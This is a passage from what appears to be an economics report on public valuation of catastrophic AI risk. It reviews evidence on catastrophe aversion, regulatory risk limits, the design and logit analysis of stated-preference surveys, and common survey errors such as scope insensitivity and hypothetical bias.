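- Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, compared the certain loss of one unidentified person in a group with an independent risk for every member. For a group of 100, each person's risk was 1 in 100, which gives a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Of 118 respondents, 100 preferred the certain loss. When Keller and Sarin repeated the test, 42 of 53 preferred the gamble.
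- Philippe Hubert and colleagues asked 22 senior French officials in 1991 what chance of an accident killing 100 or 1,000 people would be as bad as a 1-in-10 chance of one killing 10. A constant-value planner would say 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The officials' answers showed strong aversion, though their responsibility for local safety may have influenced them.
- Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues studied what people would pay to reduce risks from power generation in 2006, using a survey method called a discrete choice experiment. The nuclear accidents in their scenarios killed between 4,000 and 20,000 people. Respondents paid attention to how many an accident would kill and largely ignored how likely it was.

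The nuclear result is the most relevant to AI, because a nuclear accident is rare, frightening and outside the individual's control. Road accidents are familiar, and drivers feel they have some control over them. Rheinberger and Treich think this difference explains why the two kinds of study disagree. If so, the public's value of *a* varies with the hazard, and an analyst can't take a value from road safety and apply it to AI.

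### Fading concern for large numbers

Psychologists have a further explanation for values of a below 1. People notice the difference between one candle and two more easily than between 101 and 102, and they may respond to deaths in the same way. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues called this psychophysical numbing in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996). They cite earlier experiments on the death tolls of wars, in which the perceived size of a war rose with the number of deaths to the power of 0.32. With that exponent, a war that killed nine times as many people would seem only about twice as large. When the experimenters gave the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99.

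Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues ran three studies with American students. In the first, 54 students rated two aid programmes that would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each with unrelated programmes for jobs or transport, on a scale from −6 to +6. The small-camp programme averaged 0.45 and the large-camp programme −0.20. When the researchers then asked directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger one.

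In the second study, 162 students judged whether to send a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They would have sent it to a small camp 93% of the time and to a large camp 59% of the time. Students read that the plane would meet 45% of the need in the small camps and 2% in the large ones, which may have drawn their attention to proportions and away from the number of lives.

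The third study allows a rough estimate of a. The researchers asked 165 students how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve a $10 million grant, for diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About 65% of the students demanded more lives for the deadlier diseases, and their median answers were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. If these reductions are equally valuable, the best-fitting power function has an a of about 0.26. At that value, 10 million deaths in one event would be no worse than 66 separate deaths, which hardly anyone would defend as public policy.

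Another 28% of the students asked for the same number of lives whatever the disease, and their median answer was only 100. When the students ranked three treatments side by side and were told how many lives each would save, most put the one that saved the most lives first. So the fading depends heavily on whether people can see how many lives a measure would save.

Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization*, repeated the first two studies with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States. They found numbing in both repeats of the water-plane study, but in all three repeats of the first study they found the opposite, a preference for saving lives in the larger camp. An effect that changes direction between two similar designs is a poor basis for a national safety budget, whether analysts should respect fading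 concern where it does appear or treat it as a mistake.

### Judgements about human extinction

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that people did not generally consider human extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills most people and lets the survivors recover. The 2,507 respondents, who came from the British public, the American public and British universities, did think that humanity should prevent extinction.

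Calling extinction uniquely bad here means that going from near-extinction to extinction is a greater loss than going from no catastrophe to near-extinction. Suppose the near-extinction event kills 80% of people. If every death counts equally, the first step is four times as bad as the second. A power function makes the second step worse only if the exponent a is above 3.1, so a respondent could be strongly catastrophe-averse and still reject the claim that extinction is uniquely bad, as the majority did.

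The study is more informative about how people value the future. Schubert and colleagues found that more people judged extinction uniquely bad when the question concerned an animal species, when human extinction involved less direct harm, when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences, or when extinction meant losing a utopian future. The researchers conclude that people otherwise concentrate on the immediate deaths and suffering. An analyst who wants to count future generations should give them a separate term, because the number of people killed is a poor measure of the number who would never live.

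### Limits on frequency and deaths

Regulators have often assumed more catastrophe aversion than the surveys show. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1975 that the public seemed readier to accept a heavy toll from many small accidents than from rare severe ones. Several European countries have limits on how often a hazardous site may have accidents of each size. An analyst plots F(n), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill n or more people, and compares it with a limit of the form

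F(n) ≤ k ÷ n^b

Here k sets how strict the limit is overall, and b is the slope of the limit on a log-log graph. When b is above 1, the tolerated frequency falls faster than the death toll rises, so the limit builds in catastrophe aversion.

The Netherlands drew up the best-known example for chemical plants and similar sites, with b = 2. It served mainly as a benchmark for local authorities and was not strictly binding. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts usually extend this point to other death tolls using b = 1. The last row of the table extends both limits far beyond the accidents they were meant for.

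| Deaths | Dutch limit (b = 2) | British limit (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 10 million years | Once in 10,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in a billion years | Once in 100,000 years |
| 10 million or more | Once in 100 quadrillion years | Once in a billion years |

No developer could show that an AI model meets the Dutch limit in the last row, which allows one such disaster in about 7 million times the age of the universe. A regulator who applied it would in effect ban any model that could conceivably cause a disaster of that size, without considering what the model was worth. Even the British limit would require evidence that nobody knows how to produce. These limits also apply to each site separately, so a regulator of AI would have to decide whether to apply them to each model, each developer or the whole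 industry. If a limit applied to each model, a hundred models could all meet it while their combined risk exceeded it.

The limits can misrank options even for ordinary accidents, because a site fails if it exceeds the limit for any one number of deaths. Suppose one chemical plant has a 1-in-5-million yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people, and no other risk. That plant breaks the Dutch limit. A second plant passes because its risk is 10% below the limit at 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths. Yet the second plant causes about five times as many expected deaths, and it is also worse if the regulator squares the number killed in each accident. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little basis in theory.

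Hans Bohnenblust and Paul Slovic suggested a less rigid method in 1998, although Slovic had argued against all functions of this kind 14 years earlier. Their method weights the deaths in each possible accident by the accident's size, then multiplies the expected total by the VSL. This gives a large disaster a high dollar value, but a large enough benefit can still outweigh it. With a VSL of $10 million, safeguard B is worth $1.6 billion at a = 0.9 and $200 billion at a = 1.2. An analyst who uses this method should show the constant-value figure of $8 billion beside the weighted one, so readers can see how much of the result comes from the exponent.

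## Asking the public what a risk reduction is worth

People can't buy a lower chance of an AI disaster, and nobody could sell it to one household without also giving it to the neighbours. Wage studies can't show how the value changes when a risk is large or shared. Economic models such as the one by Growiec and Prettner don't provide this evidence either, because their results follow from an assumed utility function rather than from survey answers.

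That leaves surveys, which economists call stated-preference methods. Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, describe them as the only known way to value changes in public goods when there are no data on what people buy or do. Many economists have distrusted them. Anthony Scott wrote in 1965, "Ask a hypothetical question and you will get a hypothetical response." The argument became heated after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, because only a survey could put a dollar value on the loss to people who would never go there. Exxon's consultants argued that surveys could not measure such values reliably. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration responded by convening a panel of experts, which published guidelines in 1993.

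The 23 recommendations from Johnston and colleagues update that advice and are the best starting point for a new study. They cover decisions such as which kind of question to ask, but omit much of the detail. In *Environmental Valuation with Discrete Choice Experiments*, Mariel, Hoyos and colleagues (2021) answer the practical questions they saw doctoral students struggle with, such as how many attributes to include. *Environmental Valuation with Discrete Choice Experiments in R* (2025) adds code for every step.

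### Five ways to ask

In contingent valuation, researchers describe one change as a whole and ask people whether they would accept it at a stated price. For example, they might ask whether people would vote for a programme that cuts the chance of a particular disaster from 10 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 if it raised their taxes by $60. The researchers vary the price from person to person. If 60% say yes at $20, 50% at $60 and 35% at $120, the median willingness to pay (WTP) is $60.

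Johnston and colleagues prefer a single yes-or-no question for public goods. If people believe that the result will influence policy and that they would have to pay, their best strategy is to answer truthfully. Asking them to name their own figure lacks this advantage under most conditions, and tends to produce many zeros and many unrealistically large sums. With a yes-or-no question, though, each person gives only one answer about one risk reduction, so an analyst who wants a curve needs a separate group for each size of reduction.

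In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several attributes. MARBEFES (2026), a European marine research project, explains in its survey guide that contingent valuation treats a good such as a beach as a whole, while a choice experiment treats it as a bundle of attributes. For an AI release, the attributes might be the chance of a disaster, the number of people it would kill, the delay before useful products arrive and the cost to each taxpayer. By varying the chance and the death toll separately, researchers can estimate both the value of a risk reduction and the degree of catastrophe aversion. Researchers have already used the method on AI. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), for instance, uses it to find out which ethical principles users care about most.

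Choice experiments are harder to design and to answer, and some people cope by looking at only one or two attributes. Answering several questions also gives people more opportunity to answer strategically. For example, someone may reject an acceptable programme because they expect a cheaper one to be offered later.

In a risk-risk trade-off, people compare two risks without putting a money value on either. For example, they choose between two towns that are alike except that one has a higher risk of death from AI-enabled attacks and the other a higher risk of death on the roads. Suppose someone is indifferent between an extra 1-in-100,000 risk from AI and an extra 2-in-100,000 risk from traffic. A death from AI then counts as two traffic deaths, so if the VSL for traffic is $10 million, the VSL for AI is $20 million. This format suits people who refuse to put a price on life, and it avoids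 the problem that rich people can pay more. But the analyst has to take the $10 million from elsewhere, and any error in that figure carries over to the VSL for AI.

In a person trade-off, people compare programmes that save other people's lives. A researcher might ask how many separate deaths one programme must prevent to be as good as another that prevents a single accident killing 1,000 people. If the answer is 2,000, each death in the accident has a weight of 2, and the exponent a in the power function for catastrophe aversion is ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1,000, or 1.10. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues put a question of this kind to students, who said how many lives a treatment would have to save. This format measures catastrophe aversion more directly than any other. However, nobody pays anything, so the answers give the relative value of two programmes without showing whether either is worth its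 cost.

In participatory value evaluation, people advise the government by choosing from a list of projects, with their costs and effects, a set that fits within a fixed public budget. They may also save the money for the following year. In the flexible version they can recommend a higher or lower tax, which lets the analyst link public projects to private income. Mouter, Koster and Dekker (2019) developed the method because what people would pay privately may not reflect what they want from public policy. TU Delft's *PVE as a policy evaluation instrument* cites evidence that people's private trade-offs between travel time and accident risk are a poor guide to the trade-offs they want the government to make for them.

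Mouter, Koster and Dekker (2021), in *Participatory value evaluation for the evaluation of flood protection schemes*, report a case study on flood risk with about 2,900 Dutch citizens and show how the method fits the Kaldor-Hicks framework behind ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The statistics are less familiar, because each answer combines yes-or-no choices about projects with a continuous choice about money. *A micro-econometric framework for Participatory Value Evaluation* adapts a family of models for such data. The results may also depend on which projects are offered together, since AI safety could look like a good buy beside a costly motorway but a poor one beside a cheap vaccine.

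The right format depends on the decision. Contingent valuation is enough if a regulator has one fixed package to accept or reject, and participatory value evaluation suits a ministry dividing up a safety budget. A choice experiment is usually the best way to find out how WTP changes with the size of a risk reduction, because one sample can cover every level. Asking a second group a single yes-or-no question would be a useful check.

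### Designing the survey

Researchers start by defining the harm and the period. Suppose they want to value a lower chance that criminals will use an AI model to create a disease that kills 1 in 100 Americans, or about 3.4 million people, within the next ten years. The questionnaire should state all of these details. "A serious AI incident" would mean a data leak to one person and human extinction to another, so they would be valuing different things. Johnston and colleagues warn against words like "high" and "low" for the same reason. The questionnaire should also explain how the programme would reduce the risk, such as through compulsory security checks at AI companies, and ask whether respondents find this credible.

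The survey then states the baseline risk, here 10 in 10,000. Choosing a baseline for AI is difficult because experts disagree so widely about the risk. Someone who believes the chance is 5% may ignore the stated figure and value a far larger reduction than the one offered. Researchers can ask people for their own estimate first and check later whether they accepted the survey's figure. Presenting an invented baseline as a scientific finding would deceive people and could change how they behave afterwards, so researchers should instead say that estimates differ and ask people to suppose that this one is right.

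Using more than one baseline also helps the analyst tell whether people are paying for the size of the reduction or for reaching zero. If everyone starts from 10, the largest reduction is the only one that leaves no risk, so the two motives can't be separated. A second group that starts from 20 could value a cut of 10 that leaves a risk of 10.

The survey needs at least four risk levels, counting the baseline. With only 10 and 0, the analyst can estimate only one average value. Adding 5 can reveal a bend in the curve, but the analyst also needs 1 to tell a gradual change from a jump at zero. More levels would show the curve in more detail but require more answers. The survey platform in *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) allows at most six attributes with two to four levels each, partly because people tire quickly when there are more. If the study is mainly about the shape of the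 curve, it makes sense to keep four or five levels for risk and drop a minor attribute.

The payment has to be believable and compulsory. People can promise a donation and never make it, or leave the donating to others. Taxes are better, but many people pay no income tax, and people can pay less sales tax by buying less. Some researchers therefore use an unavoidable rise in the cost of living. The questionnaire should state who pays, how much, how often and for how long. In the example, every adult pays once, and the prices are $10, $40, $100 and $250. Most people should refuse the highest price, because otherwise the analyst has to guess how far WTP extends beyond it.

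Researchers also have to choose between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept compensation (WTA). WTA may be the right concept for an AI release that adds risk, but it is harder to measure. People often reject the idea of being paid to accept danger, and those who answer may ask for more than they would actually take. In a 1979 study of goose-hunting permits, hunters said they would sell at prices about 60% higher than those they accepted when offered cash. Most researchers therefore measure WTP. Johnston and colleagues don't think WTP should always be the default, and suggest tax reductions as one realistic way to ask about WTA.

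Small probabilities are easier to understand as pictures. Researchers often pair the number with a grid of 10,000 squares, 10 of them coloured. Ladders that compare the risk with familiar ones also work, as do short lessons with a practice question, but there is no agreed best method. Each person's own chance of dying in the disaster is 10 in a million, which would take a hundred grids to show. The survey should therefore use two separate pictures, one for the chance of the disaster and one for the share of people it would kill.

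A person who votes for the programme may be paying for their own safety, their family's or everyone's. The survey should separate these motives, which is difficult because a public programme protects everyone. It can do this by offering another group of respondents a private product, such as a protective kit, that lowers only the buyer's own risk, and by the same amount. If people would pay $45 for the kit and $60 for the programme, the extra $15 is a rough estimate of what they would pay for other people's safety. The analyst can't always add that $15 to the benefits. Someone who cares about their neighbours' overall welfare should also mind the tax those neighbours pay, so counting only the concern for the neighbours' safety would overstate the net benefit.

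Before collecting the main data, the researchers should publish a plan that sets out the main model, the curves they will compare and their rules for excluding answers. Otherwise, an analyst with four curves and several exclusion rules can pick the combination that gives the result they want. The researchers can still report analyses they thought of later, as long as they label them as unplanned.

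Piloting starts with focus groups and one-on-one interviews. Johnston and colleagues recommend at least four to six focus groups, and more when the subject is unfamiliar, as AI disasters are to most people. In the interviews, people think aloud as they answer, which can reveal misunderstandings they would hide in a group. A small trial of the full survey then shows whether the prices are in the right range and helps researchers choose which combinations to show. The example has only 12 programmes, from three reductions and four prices, but six attributes with four levels each would give 4,096. Software can select a small subset that makes the estimates as precise as possible, and researchers then check this subset for combinations that make no sense.

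The last step is choosing the sample. Researchers often use online panels whose members volunteered to take surveys. Quotas can match a panel to the population by age and income, but not by traits that nobody recorded, such as interest in technology. Inviting a random sample of addresses to an online survey costs more and avoids part of this problem, but the people who reply may still care more about AI than those who don't. If respondents would pay $60 on average and are typical of all 260 million adults, the total is $15.6 billion. If only 30% of those invited replied, and people like the other 70% would pay nothing, the total is $4.7 billion. Reporting both totals shows how much the estimate depends on what non-respondents would pay.

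Brauner uses the market researcher Bryan Orme's rule of thumb for sample size. In its usual form, the rule requires at least 500 × c ÷ (t × a) people, where c is the largest number of levels of any attribute, t is the number of questions and a is the number of options per question, excluding "none of these". With four levels and eight questions that each offer one programme, this gives 250 people. That is a minimum for estimating averages, and comparing the values of different groups requires more people.

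### From choices to WTP

Economists analyse the answers with a random-utility model. The utility that person n gets from option j has two parts:

U_nj = V_j + ε_nj

V_j is the part that the analyst can explain by the attributes, and ε_nj is everything else, such as the person's mood or distrust of the agency. Each person chooses the option with the highest total. The analyst can't see ε, so the model gives only the probability of each choice. If the ε terms are independent and follow a certain bell-like distribution (the type I extreme value distribution), the probability of choosing j is

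P_j = exp(V_j) ÷ Σ_k exp(V_k)

where the sum covers every option in the question. This is the logit formula. In the example,

V_j = β_level + β_cost × cost

where β_level is the coefficient for the risk that remains and β_cost is the coefficient for each dollar. Having no programme costs nothing and leaves the risk at 10, so its V is zero. A computer then finds the coefficients that make the observed choices most likely.

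Suppose the coefficients are 0.6 for cutting the risk to 5, 0.9 for cutting it to 1 and 1.5 for removing it, with −0.01 for each dollar. A programme that cuts the risk to 1 for $50 has a V of 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. The formula predicts that exp(0.4) ÷ (1 + exp(0.4)), or 60%, of people would choose it over no programme.

WTP is the price at which the programme is no better or worse than having none. Setting V to zero gives

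WTP = β_level ÷ (−β_cost)

For the cut to 5, that is 0.6 ÷ 0.01, or $60, the price at which the model predicts an even split. The table shows all three reductions, counting a 1-in-10,000 chance as one unit.

| Risk that remains | Total reduction | Coefficient | WTP | Value of each extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10,000 | 5 units | 0.6 | $60 | $12.00 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 units | 0.9 | $90 | $7.50 |
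| 0 | 10 units | 1.5 | $150 | $60.00 |

The disaster would kill 1 person in 100, so each unit lowers a person's own chance of death by one in a million. If people considered only their own safety, the implied VSL would be $12 million for the first five units, $7.5 million for the next four and $60 million for the last. A straight line through zero, fitted by least squares, gives $12.67 for every unit. That looks like an ordinary VSL of $12.7 million, and an analyst who reported only that figure would hide the differences between units.

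The coefficients have no meaning on their own, because their size depends on how consistently people choose. If a confusing layout made the answers twice as random, all four coefficients would halve, and WTP would be unchanged. Analysts should therefore compare WTP rather than the raw coefficients between surveys.

Because WTP is calculated by dividing one estimate by another, a small error in the cost coefficient can cause a large error in WTP. If the true coefficient could be anywhere from −0.006 to −0.014, WTP for removing the risk could range from $250 to $107. When the cost coefficient is close to zero, WTP becomes absurdly large or negative.

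Coefficients also differ between people. Suppose the cost coefficient is −0.005 for half the public and −0.02 for the other half, and everyone's coefficient for removing the risk is 1.5. The first half would pay $300 and the second $75, an average of $187.50. A cost-benefit analysis needs this average WTP. Dividing 1.5 by the average cost coefficient gives only $120, which would understate the benefit by more than a third. Mixed logit models let the coefficients vary between people, and some analysts estimate the distribution of WTP directly to avoid dividing one coefficient by another.

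The simple logit also handles similar options badly. In the example, 40% of people would choose no programme over the $50 one. If a second agency offered an identical programme at the same price, the formula predicts that only 25% would choose no programme, although people have no new reason to change their minds. This error comes from an assumption called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The assumption is harmless when each question offers one programme, but it can distort the results when people choose among several similar ones. Mixed logit relaxes it.

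### Comparing the possible curves

Giving each risk level its own coefficient, as in the example, is the stepwise form. It assumes nothing about the shape of the curve. Many published studies assume a straight line instead, which Johnston and colleagues accept only as a first approximation near the levels studied. If x is the size of the reduction in units, the main alternatives are

- linear: WTP = b × x
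- logarithmic: WTP = b × ln(1 + x), in which each further unit is worth less
- power: WTP = b × x^k, in which each further unit is worth less if k is below 1 and more if k is above 1
- linear with a premium: WTP = b × x, plus a fixed sum if no risk remains

The table shows the best fit of each to the three WTP figures.

| Form | Cut to 5 | Cut to 1 | Cut to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise (the survey's estimates) | $60 | $90 | $150 |
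| Linear, b = 12.67 | $63 | $114 | $127 |
| Logarithmic, b = 47.3 | $85 | $109 | $113 |
| Power, b = 5.9 and k = 1.35 | $52 | $114 | $132 |
| Linear, b = 10.47, with a $45 premium | $52 | $94 | $150 |

The power function fits a little better than the straight line but is more misleading. The value per unit falls from $12 to $7.50 before it jumps, yet an analyst who saw only k = 1.35 would conclude that each unit is worth more than the one before. No smooth curve that bends in only one direction can reproduce both the fall and the jump. The line with a premium comes close because it includes a jump.

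In a real study, the analyst fits each form to the individual choices and compares the log-likelihoods, which measure how well each model predicts them. A form with more coefficients always fits at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so the comparison has to penalize the extra ones. Suppose 250 people answer eight questions each, and the log-likelihood is −1,290 for the linear form and −1,282 for the stepwise form. Three standard comparisons give the following results:

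- The likelihood-ratio test doubles the difference, which gives 16. The stepwise form has two more coefficients, for which the 5% threshold is 5.99, so the test rejects the straight line.
- The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is twice the number of coefficients minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower is better. It favours the stepwise form by 2,572 to 2,584.
- The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces "twice" in the first term with the logarithm of the number of choices, here 7.6. The stepwise form wins by only 2,594.4 to 2,595.2, which is practically a tie.

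The disagreement suggests that 250 people are too few to determine the curve's shape, even though they satisfy the rule of thumb. The likelihood-ratio test also overstates the evidence if the analyst treats eight answers from one person as answers from eight people. Mariel and colleagues describe another way to choose between models, cross-validation, in which the analyst fits each form to part of the sample and tests how well it predicts everyone else's choices. This exposes a curve that fits only by chance.

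A good fit is still only weak evidence of how people value reductions they were not shown. The stepwise form gives no value for a cut to 3, so the analyst has to interpolate. The smallest reduction in the example is five units, so the example cannot show whether people would pay something for any programme, however little it achieved. Adding a cut from 10 to 9 would help to answer that.

Using a straight line or stepwise values can change which programmes pass a cost-benefit test. Suppose one programme would cut the risk from 10 to 5 in one country, and another would cut it from 1 to 0 in a second country. Each programme costs $10 billion, and each country has 260 million adults. With the straight line, the first programme is worth $16.5 billion and the second $3.3 billion, so only the first passes. With the stepwise values, each is worth $15.6 billion, so both pass. The second result assumes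 that people who start from 1 would value the last unit as highly as people who start from 10, and that the extra money for reaching zero reflects a considered preference rather than a reaction to the word "zero". The researchers can check the first assumption by giving another group a baseline of 1.

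## Telling a real preference from a survey error

In the invented survey with four risk levels, respondents valued each of the first five units of risk reduction at $12, each of the next four at $7.50, and the last unit, which eliminated the risk, at $60. Those differences may reflect what people want, or people may have misunderstood the numbers. Real surveys find similar differences, and several known errors can cause them.

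A limited budget makes WTP rise less than proportionally with the size of the risk reduction, but the effect is noticeable only for large reductions. With γ = 2 and a life worth 180 years of consumption, doubling a reduction from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000 should multiply WTP by 1.98, which no survey could distinguish from 2. Increasing a reduction tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, should multiply WTP by only about 4. A flat response to tiny reductions is therefore a sign of survey error, while a response that flattens for reductions of a percentage point or more may reflect a real preference. The dead-anyway effect also flattens the response, because each further unit of risk reduction is worth less as survival becomes more likely, but it is very small unless the baseline risk is high.

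### Payments that barely rise with the reduction

Scope insensitivity is economists' term for a failure to respond to the size of a benefit. EPA's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), the proceedings of a workshop, reports that when James Hammitt and John Graham asked Americans about airbags, doubling the reduction in risk raised WTP by only 23%. In another comparison, a 50% larger reduction raised it by 6%. Arithmetic was part of the problem, since 32% of their respondents did not know that 5 in 100,000 is smaller than 1 in 10,000.

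Phaedra Corso joined Hammitt and Graham to test whether pictures would help. They told 1,104 Americans that a side-impact airbag would lower the annual risk of dying in a crash to 1.5 in 10,000. For some people the risk started at 2.0 in 10,000 and for others at 2.5, so the second group should have been willing to pay about twice as much. Nobody saw both versions, so people could not compare the two to make their answers consistent. They also randomly gave each person a risk ladder with a linear scale, one with a logarithmic scale, a sheet of 25,000 dots or no picture. The table shows the preliminary results, with 95% ranges calculated from the standard errors.

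| Visual aid | WTP for the larger cut ÷ WTP for the smaller | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.75 to 1.62 |
| Linear scale | 1.37 | 0.93 to 2.04 |
| Logarithmic scale | 1.65 | 1.12 to 2.44 |
| Dots | 1.92 | 1.28 to 2.89 |

Without a picture, the median person would have paid about $233 for the smaller cut in risk and $256 for the larger. That is $466 and $256 per 1-in-10,000 reduction, so an analyst would have concluded that the value per unit of reduction falls very quickly as the cut gets larger. With the dots, the values per 1-in-10,000 reduction were $318 and $306, which are nearly the same, so the steep fall came from the questionnaire.

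In the published version, *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) found that WTP responded to the size of the risk reduction with each of the three visual aids but not without one. WTP was consistent with proportionality only with the dots or the logarithmic scale. For the dots, this is weak evidence of proportionality, because the preliminary range is wide enough to include a moderate curve in either direction. The difference between the dots and no picture also narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

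Researchers can test for this error as Corso and her colleagues did, by giving separate groups different risk reductions and comparing their WTP with the benchmark. Finding that WTP rises with the size of the reduction doesn't rule out the error. *The Willingness To Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* (Alberini, Krupnick and colleagues, 2001) found such a rise in both Canada and the United States. Yet *How Much Will People Pay for Longevity* (Krupnick, 2001) gives a Canadian VSL of C$1.2 million to C$3.8 million, depending on the size of the reduction. An agency could therefore triple the estimated value of its rule by choosing a different VSL from that range.

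### Paying extra to reach zero

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, interviewed over 1,500 consumers at a shopping mall and a hardware store in North Carolina. Each person considered a $10 insecticide or a $2 toilet cleaner that caused two kinds of injury, each at a rate of 15 per 10,000 bottles. The interviewers asked how much more people would pay for safer versions. The table shows the extra payment for each successive cut in both risks.

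| Injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles | Insecticide, no young children | Insecticide, young children | Cleaner, no young children | Cleaner, young children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 15 to 10 | $1.04 | $1.84 | $0.65 | $0.99 |
| From 10 to 5 | $0.34 | $0.54 | $0.19 | $0.24 |
| From 5 to 0 | $2.41 | $5.71 | $0.83 | $0.99 |

Viscusi and his co-authors interpret the fall between the first two rows as the diminishing value that economic theory predicts, and the jump in the third as a premium for certainty. Their explanation of the jump is well supported, since 59% to 75% of people in each group valued the last step above the middle one. Their explanation of the fall is less convincing, because spending a dollar makes nobody noticeably poorer, and with risks this small the first two steps should, in theory, be worth almost the same. It seems more likely that many people would pay about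 a dollar for any safer bottle, which is another case of scope insensitivity.

The premium for zero could be a real preference. Viscusi and colleagues suggest that eliminating a risk spares people the anxiety of thinking about it. But their data cast doubt on this explanation. Adults without young children would pay $2.05 to remove only the insecticide's inhalation risk, $1.85 to remove only its skin-poisoning risk, and $3.78 to remove both. If people were paying the premium to stop worrying about the bottle, they should have been willing to pay more than $3.90, the sum of the separate amounts, to remove both risks, because only then is the bottle safe. People may worry about each injury separately, though, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

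A better test is to describe the same reduction in two ways. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein did this in 1982 with a vaccine that would halve a 20% risk of disease. 40% of people wanted it when told it protected half of those who took it, compared with 57% when told it gave complete protection against one of two equally common strains. A safeguard that blocks every biological attack but no cyberattacks could get the same undeserved boost in an AI survey. If the boost disappears when researchers describe the safeguard as a partial cut in total risk, people were responding to the wording.

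### Giving small probabilities too much weight

According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, people treat small probabilities as if they were larger. A common formula for the weight on a probability p is

w(p) = δp^g ÷ (δp^g + (1 − p)^g)

In a 1999 experiment, Richard Gonzalez and George Wu estimated that δ was 0.77 and g was 0.44 for the median participant. With those values, a risk of 10 in 10,000 gets a weight of 3.6%, a risk of 5 in 10,000 gets 2.6%, a risk of 1 in 10,000 gets 1.3% and a risk of zero gets no weight. Cutting the risk from 1 in 10,000 to zero is then worth about seven times as much as the average cut of 1 in 10,000 between 10 and 5 in 10,000.

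In the four-level survey, the last unit was worth five times as much as each of the first five, so probability weighting could explain the jump. It can't explain the fall from $12 to $7.50, because the weighting formula makes each unit near zero worth more than the one before. The shape of the curve can therefore suggest which error to look for. A stronger test is to measure the same people's probability weights with simple money gambles, recalculate the curve using those weights, and see how much of the non-linearity remains.

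Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, ran a simpler version of this test, using weights from the 1999 experiment. They asked 300 people in Britain to choose between a certain quality of life and gambles in which the chance of a worse one was as low as 1 in a million. From the choices, they estimated what level of life satisfaction, if everyone had it, people would consider as good as Britain's unequal distribution, which averages 7.45 out of 10. Their four estimates were 0.46 to 1.76 points below that average before the correction for weighting and 0.30 to 0.74 points below it afterwards. Weighting might therefore account for more than half of the largest gap, but people still appeared averse to risk and inequality.

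The correction is poorly supported for rare events. Cooper and colleagues found no study that had measured the weights below a probability of 1%. At 1 in a million, the formula multiplies the risk by about 2,000 with the median participant's values and by 30,000 with the most extreme participant's. An analyst can use the correction to see how sensitive a result is, but has no good reason to prefer either multiplier.

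### Answers that cost nothing

People often say they would pay more than they actually do when asked for the money, an error known as hypothetical bias. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies that compared stated payments with real ones. The median ratio of stated to real payments was 1.35, and a few ratios were much higher.

If everyone exaggerates by the same percentage, the curve moves up but keeps its shape. If people instead add a fixed sum to show support for the cause, the curve flattens. Suppose someone would really pay $20 for one reduction and $40 for another twice as large, but adds $20 to both answers. The stated amounts are then $40 and $60, so the second reduction seems to be worth only 50% more than the first.

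Researchers can check for survey error by offering one group a private safety product for real money and another group the same product hypothetically, with two sizes of risk reduction in each group. Any correction to the survey values for a lower chance of AI disaster has to come from a private product of this kind, such as a protective kit. A cheaper check is to ask people who said yes how sure they are and repeat the analysis counting only the confident yes answers.

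### Refusals and disbelief

A person who would pay nothing may place no value on safety, or may think that the AI company should pay. A zero given for the second reason is a protest answer. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people would pay $75 on average and 200 would pay nothing, 120 of them in protest. Mean willingness to pay is $60 if the analyst counts everyone and about $68 without the protesters. A follow-up question about people's reasons can identify protesters, and offering another group a programme funded by a levy on companies shows whether people were objecting to who would pay.

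Refusals are harder to handle when a measure adds risk. Viscusi, Magat and Huber asked what discount people would want if both injury rates rose from 15 to 16 per 10,000 bottles, and 62% to 77% said they would not buy the product at any price. Insecticide buyers without young children who did name a figure wanted $2.86 on average, about 14 times what similar buyers would pay for each unit of reduction. Dropping the refusals would leave only the 23% of that group who were most willing to bear risk. Treating refusals as demands for infinite compensation isn't credible either, because these people already used such products at a risk of 15 per 10,000. The analyst can only report how many refused and show the result for several assumed values.

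In *Robustness of VSL Values from Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Alberini (2005) examines how outliers, undesirable responses and modelling choices affect the VSL. An analyst who excludes respondents should report the estimate with and without them.

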